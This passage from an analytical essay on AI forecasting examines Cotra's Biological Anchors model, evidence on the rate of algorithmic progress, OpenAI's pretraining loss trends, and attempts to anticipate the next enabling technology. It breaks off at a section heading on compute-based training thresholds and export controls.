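Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so Biological Anchors used several estimates from biology, called anchors. The simplest starts from the human brain, which by a common estimate does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Over the first 30 years of life, about a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI used about a third of that to train GPT-3, which clearly did not match an adult's general abilities.

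People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, so other anchors estimated the compute needed to train a brain-sized network by the methods of 2020. Suppose such a network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If the network must run for an hour before an attempt can be judged a success or failure, each example takes 3,600 times as much compute, and the total is 3.6 × 10³³ FLOP. If it must run for a year, the total is about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Cotra called the time per example the horizon and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

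The highest anchor was the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. It counted only nematodes, which are tiny worms, and treated the contribution of every other animal as negligible. Critics found this ridiculous, but it made little difference to the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. Whether by good design or luck, the result barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

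On the other side of the comparison is effective compute, which is a product of three factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer spends three times as much as before, a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and better algorithms reach the same result with half the compute. Training compute has then grown 6-fold and effective compute 12-fold.

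Strictly, the model forecasts when someone could afford the compute to build the AI, not when someone will build it. The Cold Takes blog's summary of the method treats the two as roughly the same.

### Where an unforeseen enabler would enter

The model can include the effect of an enabler that nobody foresaw. Graphics cards raised FLOP per dollar, and AlexNet's success raised spending. The model has no separate factor for labeled photographs or web text, but forecasters usually count gains from better data as algorithmic progress. If enablers keep arriving as often as they used to, a trend fitted to the past already accounts for them.

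This works for a stream of small improvements, but Cotra recognized that progress also comes in jumps. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she described a "breakthrough" as a change that takes training a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Backpropagation was such a breakthrough for neural networks. The studies she drew on measured only steady improvement, so she could not use them to estimate how often breakthroughs happen.

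For steady algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet. The 2019 network needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across all six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Programs for certain planning problems had improved at a similar rate for two decades, and a survey of six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

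Cotra then assumed a slower gain of about 30% a year, which halves the compute required roughly every 32 months. Researchers had been working directly on these narrow benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other, and that many readers would want to change it.

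### The rate that was too low

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. That moved the middle estimate from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold.

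The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a millionfold at each rate. At 3.6-fold a year, for example, it takes log 1,000,000 / log 3.6 = 10.8 years. The other expected figures imply the 2.8 for training compute.

| Assumption | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 10.8 |
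| Expected, but with Hernandez and Brown's rate | 2.8× | 1.7× | 4.7× | 9.0 |
| Expected, but with the measured algorithmic rate | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 6.5 |
| Measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 5.8 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for more than four of the five years between the top and bottom rows. Nearly two of those years come from Cotra assuming a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, and the rest come from their rate itself. She and Davidson came close on spending and FLOP per dollar, which is impressive because they had to predict the enormous data centers that companies have since built. They made a smaller error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs.

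Errors in a growth rate matter more the further ahead one looks. Over a gap of a trillionfold, the expected rate takes 21.6 years and the measured one 11.7. Counting from 2020, that is the difference between about 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own middle date was later still, partly because her model had the growth in spending slow down.)

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. Cotra's report had given a date that early less than a 10% chance. Two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had identified one reason for this overconfidence. Cotra spread her uncertainty over the anchors but entered core variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers. If she had let that rate range from 1.3 to 3, the model would have given early dates a much higher probability.

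Nobody can yet judge the forecast date, but the report's structure has held up better than its conclusion, since changing one input brings the answer close to what many forecasters now expect. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra spent her effort on the wrong parts of the model. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only in passing.

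### Why a yearly rate misleads

Hernandez and Brown compared networks trained to the same target, AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 that target was easy to reach and left little room for improvement. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models agree surprisingly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every 8 months. A 2025 study of prices found a gain of about 3-fold a year, or a halving every 7½ months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4-fold a year, or a halving every 6 months. But all three estimates cover a period in which developers were also training much larger models, so they cannot show how much algorithms would have improved without that growth.

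Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the algorithmic gains, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main improvements one by one on small models, they could account for less than 10-fold. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another 10-fold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

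Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Until 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that process a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, processes many tokens at once. On small models it needs only a little less compute than an LSTM, but the saving grows with the size of the training run. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

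Such a gain can grow because loss usually falls as a power of training compute, *C*:

loss = floor + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Suppose an old and a new method have the same floor and do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the new method's *α* is 1.2 times as large. Above that point, if the new method uses *n* times 10¹⁵ FLOP, the old one needs *n*^1.2 times 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it, so the new method saves a factor of *n*^0.2. The saving is about 6-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 100-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. These exponents are only illustrative, but they show how a single idea can keep producing "algorithmic progress" for years. A developer whose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year would record a gain of 29% a year from this idea alone.

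Cotra's formula multiplies the algorithmic gain by training compute as if the two were independent. If much of the gain depends on scale, they rise together, and they would also slow together if developers ran out of money or chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises this possibility and calls bottlenecks in compute "still plausible". As evidence against it, he notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research and reported no foreseeable bottlenecks.

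Gains can also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold gain from better text on very small models, and the gain may be smaller in large ones. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of the models behind an estimate of algorithmic progress before applying it to models of other sizes.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that better inputs could not have fixed Cotra's method. He did not trust the anchors, because the compute a task needs depends on how it is done, and a brain may do it differently from a machine. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with airplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could build in 1920. A trend in the cost of earlier attempts would not have helped anyone predict the change.

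He argued that a forecast of the 2050s looked too late. Deep learning might succeed sooner than Cotra thought, and if it did not, researchers would have thirty years to find something better and probably would.

So far the first branch has come true. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in February 2026 that no new paradigm had arrived and that measurements of progress had mostly kept to their trends. He found two breaks in those trends. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Around 2024, models became able to complete much longer tasks after developers taught them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. He judged that second change too small to be what Yudkowsky had meant.

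That judgment is debatable. Developers produced these reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared, and that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. On the fourth measure, where progress did not speed up, models had only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training them for.

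Almost any improvement can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute once it has happened. Effective compute is therefore useful for describing the past, but a defender who makes Cotra's model fit by counting all this as algorithmic progress has only weak evidence that the method can predict. A better test is whether a rate chosen beforehand held, and Cotra's did not.

Yudkowsky's own forecast is hard to score because he declined to name a year. He was right about the direction of Cotra's error. His more distinctive claim was that a new approach would overtake the trend. Reasoning models are the best candidate so far for such an approach, but they are still large neural networks trained by backpropagation on graphics chips.

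### If AI does the research

Cotra's 2020 model also assumed steady algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the current speed to AI doing research work.

This implies an even larger change in the algorithmic factor, because AI research does not directly speed up the purchase of chips. If effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, doubling the pace means growth of 10.7², or about 114-fold. With training compute still growing 3.6-fold, the algorithmic gain would have to rise from 3-fold to about 32-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is slightly more than three times as fast, close to Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3 times. Growing a millionfold would then take just under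 three years. (All this assumes that METR's measure, an index of test scores, rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute.)

Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. They also need computers for experiments. She assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so speeding up discoveries 2- to 3-fold with the same computers takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to about 10 times because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

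*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further speed-up, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of improvement doubled once. Anthropic's doubling could simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than OpenAI's.

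METR withheld its reasons for crediting AI, along with most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for a forecast because a late gain from reinforcement learning would happen once, whereas AI assistance could keep increasing the rate.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a second record of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, partly to propose loss as a basis for safety limits. The losses measure how well each model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the models' training.

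Cotra, who now works at METR, analyzed the figures with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. A fall of 0.022 means the typical probability of the right token rises by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by about 17%. According to the fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 over the previous three and a quarter years.

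The power law above implies the opposite. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be slightly smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, such as how fast OpenAI added compute or the quality of its algorithms and data. We can't tell which from the published losses, because OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question.

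In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offers an explanation that needs no unusual burst of discovery. gw writes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing capacity it had already built up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another big run between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra five or six months later. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the explanation to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

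The losses give this explanation some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, a year before the break. Part of the later improvement therefore only brought newer models to a level that OpenAI had already reached by building a larger model. Ignoring the break, a single line drawn from late 2022 to November 2026 shows the loss falling by roughly 0.05 a year. A delay followed by catching up could split that steady decline into a slow period and then a fast one.

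But GPT-6.2 has gone well beyond GPT-4.5, and an unreleased model has gone further still, so the newest models have done more than catch up. A backlog of delayed research also runs out eventually, so if the loss is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, the backlog will no longer be a good explanation and a faster rate of discovery will look much more likely. For now, extending the fast line for five years would mean relying on nine months of data.

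Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses before and after the change may not be comparable. The change could distort the earlier part of the record, but it came in 2024 and can't by itself explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the break.

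It is less clear what a fall in loss means for a model's capabilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and in that time OpenAI's models improved enormously through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not reflect this later stage of training. In 2026 the reverse happened when loss broke from its trend but two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, while a capability test usually lets a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so a model's loss could improve without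 an equal improvement on capability tests.

Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the chart of losses. Like Moravec's forecasts, a forecast of loss leaves out what the machine will be able to do.

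## Whether the next enabler could be anticipated

Moravec and Kurzweil extended price trends without specifying which technology would sustain them. Other forecasters have tried to name coming technologies, estimate when a breakthrough is due, or work out what is holding AI back and look for possible fixes.

### Lists of coming technologies

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel assess the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted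 as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 passed, although Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% of those in other fields. The judges gave high marks to the "pervasive business use of computers" and very low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, which anyone could see in 1967. That is encouraging for forecasters who extend price trends, but they can extend a trend without knowing what will sustain it.

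Military forecasters seem to have done better still. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, giving full marks if anyone in a developed country had a tested, working version by 2020, even if no army used it. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles 0.65.

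Some of these forecasts were easy. One was that a tank would fire a laser-guided munition, which Soviet tanks had been able to do since the 1980s. But the 81 forecasts could not all come true, because one was that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another was that no aircraft or ground vehicle would.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter rule. By Kott and Perconti's account, it counted a forecast as correct only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would need the event to happen between 2014 and 2026. Of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead, 14% passed, compared with 38–39% of shorter-range ones.

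Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring, since Kott and Perconti gave full marks for a technology that arrived decades early. Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The enablers of deep learning fit this pattern, since the people who recognized their uses gave no dates.

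None of these scores reflects technologies that the forecasters missed, because judges check only what is on a list. Kott and Perconti call this the most profound limitation of their study, and warn that a country could face a catastrophic surprise from a weapon it had failed to anticipate. Such misses are fairly common. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko gives computers and mobile phones as examples of technologies whose success surprised many people, sometimes including their inventors.

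Asking experts continuously doesn't remove the problem. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) reviewed three systems that collect expert opinion on many fields of technology. It criticized one for keeping mostly to well-understood technologies and paying too little attention to wild cards and second-order effects.

Kahn and Wiener's first forecast comes closest to allowing for unplanned uses. They predicted that lasers, then seven years old, would have many applications, including sensing, measuring, communication, cutting and welding, and the judges rated this forecast among the best four. By listing broad functions, they covered supermarket scanners without having to think of them, which partly avoids Kauffman's objection that nobody can list every use of a thing. But such a broad forecast is vague. A 2001 forecast that graphics chips would find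 many uses in scientific computing would have been right, but it would have given nobody reason to expect AlexNet.

### When is the next breakthrough due?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander tries to estimate the wait for a new approach without guessing what it would be. The essay is a reply to people who think that large language models (LLMs) can never match human intelligence and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

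Suppose a field has gone *s* years since its last great breakthrough. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere between that breakthrough and the next, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half of the gap, which would mean that more than *s* years remain. For more than *t* years to remain, the *s* years so far must make up less than *s*/(*s* + *t*) of the whole gap. Since every position in the gap is equally likely, that fraction is also the probability:

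chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

If *s* is the number of years since the last breakthrough, the median wait for the next one is *s* years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within *s*/3 years. Alexander dates transformers to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so *s* is 9 or 16, depending on which counts as the last breakthrough.

| | A successor as important as transformers | A successor as important as deep learning |
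|---|---|---|
| Years since the last one | 9 | 16 |
| 25% chance within | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% chance within | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% chance within | 27 years | 48 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 36% | 24% |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should give the necessary breakthrough a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

The numbers depend on which version of Lindy's law one uses. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilizations might last, makes the *average* remaining life proportional to age. If the average wait equals *s*, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is the square of the fraction above. The median wait for a successor to transformers is then 3.7 years rather than 9 years, and the chance of one arriving within 17 months is 25%. Under Alexander's version, the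 average wait is infinite because very long waits have so much weight.

More basically, either version of the formula needs a justification. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the formula famous. According to Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

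The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument is flawed. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap if you don't know how long the gap has lasted. Once you do know, the forecast depends on how long such gaps usually are. Gott's formula is then correct only if the chance that a gap exceeds *x* years is proportional to 1/*x*, which means that no length is typical. In that case, the chance that a gap passes *s* + *t* years after reaching *s* is 1/(*s* + *t*) divided by 1/*s*, or *s*/(*s* + *t*).

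Dogs do have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but Gott declined the bet. By 2008 all six dogs were dead. Caves also noted that the formula gave the Chicago Cubs, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1908, only an even chance of winning again within 99 years. The Cubs won in 2016.

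AI research has typical time scales too. A doctorate takes about five years, a new generation of chips comes about every two years, and the number of researchers has grown enormously. Alexander expects this growth, and research by AI itself, to bring the next breakthrough sooner than the formula suggests, so he treats the formula as an upper bound on the wait. He may be right, but then the forecast depends mainly on the expected growth, and Lindy's law adds little.

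The choice of breakthroughs matters at least as much. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. The list omits backpropagation, convolutional networks and AlexNet. Someone who thinks reasoning models were as important as transformers would set *s* to 2 and get a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months.

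The next enabler may already have been described, perhaps in a thesis. Linnainmaa had described backpropagation by 1970, but a list of AI breakthroughs from 1975 would not have mentioned it.

In two quick tests on Alexander's own dates, the formula's range missed the actual year. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 entry, it gave a 50% chance that the next would come between 1979 and 2003, but deep learning came in 2010. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it gave 2018 to 2034, but transformers arrived in 2017. Other starting years, such as 1980, would do better, and a range whose longest wait is nine times its shortest should succeed fairly often.

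Alexander also argues that a new approach would take effect quickly. It took five years to get from transformers to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time acquiring computing power they now have. The history of backpropagation supports this, since the main obstacle to its success was hardware. But AlexNet also needed labeled photographs, and a new method might need something equally specific that no laboratory has collected.

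### Starting from today's shortages

A forecaster can start with whatever is limiting AI and look for what might relieve it, as Ehrlich started with a disease and looked for a dye to treat it. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency named slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Language model developers are also short of good new text.

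AI companies are already reusing the electricity supply of Bitcoin mines. Bitcoin miners earn money by making trillions of guesses at a number, on chips that can do almost nothing else and are useless for AI. But the mining sites have large grid connections, which a new data center may wait years to get. In 2024 Core Scientific, a large American miner, agreed to host AI hardware for the cloud company CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. In 2025 Microsoft signed a $9.7 billion contract for AI computing with another miner, IREN. CoreWeave began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics cards.

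At least one company anticipated this. In 2018, Core Scientific was already advertising itself as both an AI and a blockchain business. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, but recovered in time to sign with CoreWeave. It was right about the use, but anyone who had bought its shares because of that forecast would have done badly for a few years.

Some data centers have turned to jet engines for power. In 2025 the American company ProEnergy was rebuilding used airliner engines as generators for them. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, announced a 42-megawatt turbine based on its engine design and an order for 29 of them from the data center developer Crusoe. Engineers have used modified jet engines to generate electricity for more than half a century, so this exaptation predates AI data centers. A planner who foresaw the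 power shortage could have found such turbines already on sale. Foreseeing the shortage was harder, because it required predicting how much people would spend on AI.

Mining sites and jet engines may not count as enablers. They let companies build data centers sooner, but it is hard to name an advance in AI that would have come much later without them. High-bandwidth memory, the kind in short supply, is more plausibly an enabler because today's leading AI chips depend on it. AMD and the Korean company SK Hynix developed it for graphics, and AMD first sold it on a gaming card in 2015. The games market has therefore funded both the GPUs and the memory that deep learning needs.

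The shortage of text has led developers to reuse software that checks answers. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade. Programmers have long written automatic tests to catch bugs, and developers now use those tests to judge whether a model has fixed the code. In mathematics, Leonardo de Moura began Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, at Microsoft in 2013. Google DeepMind used Lean in 2024 to train AlphaProof, a system that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

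As with graphics chips, someone who needed the technology saw its use early. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, argued that teaching AI to translate mathematics into a form that software can check was a promising path to general reasoning.

Starting from a shortage and looking for ways to relieve it is therefore better than expert lists for finding new uses for existing things. It is less useful for predicting dates, and it can miss an advance that makes the shortage irrelevant.

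### A brain on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects an advance of that kind. In 2025 he argued that LLMs will never match the most capable humans across the board, and that a different method will do so with far less compute.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, repeats much the same circuit millions of times and uses it for vision, language and planning. He infers that one fairly simple learning method produces most of these abilities. He adds that the method can't be very complicated, because a genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify the brain along with the rest of the body. Nobody knows what the method is, but he thinks someone will probably find it within 5 to 25 years.

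Byrnes guesses that the method could train an AI with human abilities using a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data center chips could do that in a little over three weeks at their 16-bit peak, and a single RTX 4090 could do it in about four years.

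Critics doubt that the model would fit on a gaming card. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one weight stored in one byte, the model needs 100 terabytes of memory, about 4,000 times what an RTX 4090 has. Byrnes could answer that a connection may hold much less useful information than a weight does, but nobody knows how many connections one weight can replace.

The history of language models is also evidence against a breakthrough that needs little compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains came from changes that help more as models grow. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their work, suggests that growing compute may have driven much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Someone comparing a transformer with an LSTM on one gaming card would have seen little reason to switch. In a note added in July 2026,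 Byrnes replied that this pattern comes from LLMs' dependence on data and compute and would not apply to a brain-like method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* offers him slight support, treating the pattern as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from the past.

Another objection is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes answered that good ideas can stay hidden for a long time, citing the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The proof fits his view that a long-standing problem can still have a solution, but it fits less well with his expectation that LLMs would contribute to the search for a new method only as ordinary research tools do.

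For forecasters, the crucial disagreement is over how much warning there would be. Critics say that new technologies usually appear first in a poor version, so people would see a brain-like AI doing modest things and have time to react. Byrnes expects the method to go from looking irrelevant to surpassing people at everything in at most about two years, and possibly with no gap at all. The critics describe the more usual pattern, but outsiders had only about a year's warning of deep learning, between the Swiss group's image-recognition records of 2011 and AlexNet.

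Byrnes has named a use, a range of dates and a size, which is more than the inventors of backpropagation did. But his range of dates is too wide to plan around, and tracking the trend in training compute would not help a planner anticipate a method that needs so little of it. The planner would instead have to follow small experiments by people most of the field ignores.

### The algorithms that AI found in 2026

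In October and November 2026, AI models produced new methods for two of the most common calculations in computing. One of these calculations, matrix multiplication, makes up almost all the work of training, so a faster method seems like an ideal enabler.

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting a large table into four blocks, and each block into four more, repeats the saving at every level and lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. According to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), later researchers lowered it to just above 2.37, and an OpenAI model reached 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. Rafael Pass soon published an independent proof, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication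 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the method.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4, with the exponent checked in Lean. The proof refutes the long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

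For *n* = 4,096, the size of one of AlexNet's layers, *n*³ is 69 billion and *n*^2.25 is 134 million, which is 512 times smaller. But an exponent describes only how the work grows with *n*. The actual number of operations is *c* × *n*^2.25 for some constant *c*, and methods with low exponents tend to have enormous constants. The ordinary method takes 2*n*³ FLOP, so the new one does less arithmetic only when *n*^0.75 is greater than *c*/2. That would happen above about 4,000 rows if *c* were 1,000, and above about 40 million rows if *c* were a million. A single table with 40 million rows would fill about 3 petabytes in 16-bit numbers.

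Arithmetic also accounts for only part of the running time on a real chip. Strassen's method has a small constant and is 57 years old, yet the people who train neural networks rarely use it. On Nvidia's V100, again with *n* = 4,096, the ordinary product takes 1.1 ms at the chip's peak rate. One level of Strassen's method saves 0.14 ms by doing seven block products instead of eight, but it also needs 18 additions of blocks. If the chip does them one at a time, it moves about 450 megabytes to and from memory, which takes 0.5 ms at 900 gigabytes per second. Done this way, Strassen's method is slower than the ordinary one until *n* reaches about 15,000. Programmers can merge some of the additions into other steps, but they also have to cope with larger rounding errors.

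The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), makes the same distinction about OpenAI's result. The proof shows that any exact method needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. This bound counts steps in a theoretical model of computing, not running time, and it doesn't directly make existing GPUs faster.

The limit may be more useful to a forecaster than the method. At *n* = 4,096 it is 67 million multiplications, about a thousandth of the ordinary number, and no exact method can use fewer. The limit doesn't apply to approximate methods. Neural networks already tolerate 16-bit rounding, and a developer might accept a slightly wrong product if it could be computed much faster.

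The other calculation is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers. In October OpenAI published a method that takes very slightly fewer, and in November it proved that the best possible is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, in the usual model of such calculations. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. A method that reached this limit would be only four or five times faster than the standard one, even with equal constant factors, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel that gain. Most large language models don't use Fourier transforms, so a faster method would help medical scanners and radio equipment more.

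By early December, two months after the methods appeared, nobody seems to have reported a practical use for either. That is very little time, given that photographs, the quickest of deep learning's enablers, took five years from first use to breakthrough. The methods also can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, because that began in February.

The way OpenAI found these results may matter more for AI than the results do. 凤凰网 reports that the company gave its models about 4,000 research questions and has published 730 manuscripts from 375 lines of work. Each published result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. Ehrlich's search through dyes produced nothing for two decades, and a search at OpenAI's speed could test far more candidate solutions to a known bottleneck. However, OpenAI's questions came from open research problems, and many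 of the answers only had to be true. A better way to train a network also has to run fast on real chips and keep working as the network grows, and testing that at full size could take far more compute than three hours of thinking.

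## Rules that rest on compute: training thresholds and chip export controls

Lawmakers also use computing power to measure AI in two kinds of rule. Training thresholds place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and export controls restrict who can buy the most powerful chips. Either kind of rule could fail to cover an important advance if a new enabler changed how much compute AI needs or which chips can supply it.

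### Why lawmakers chose compute

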